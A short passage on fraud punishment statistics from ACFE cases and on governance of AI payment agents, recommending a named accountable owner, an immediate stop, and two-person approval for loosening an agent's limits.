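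Punishment for fraud is common but uneven. In ACFE's cases, companies dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Of the referred cases, 72% ended in a guilty or no-contest plea or a conviction at trial. But 12% of owners and executives received no punishment from the company, compared with 2% of employees and managers. Deterrence is therefore weakest for the people with the most power to override a control. When agents handle money, that group may also include anyone who can edit a prompt.

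COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner who is accountable for its results and has the authority to change it. The owner of an agent that pays suppliers should be able to stop it immediately, but any change that loosens the agent's limits should need a second person's approval.
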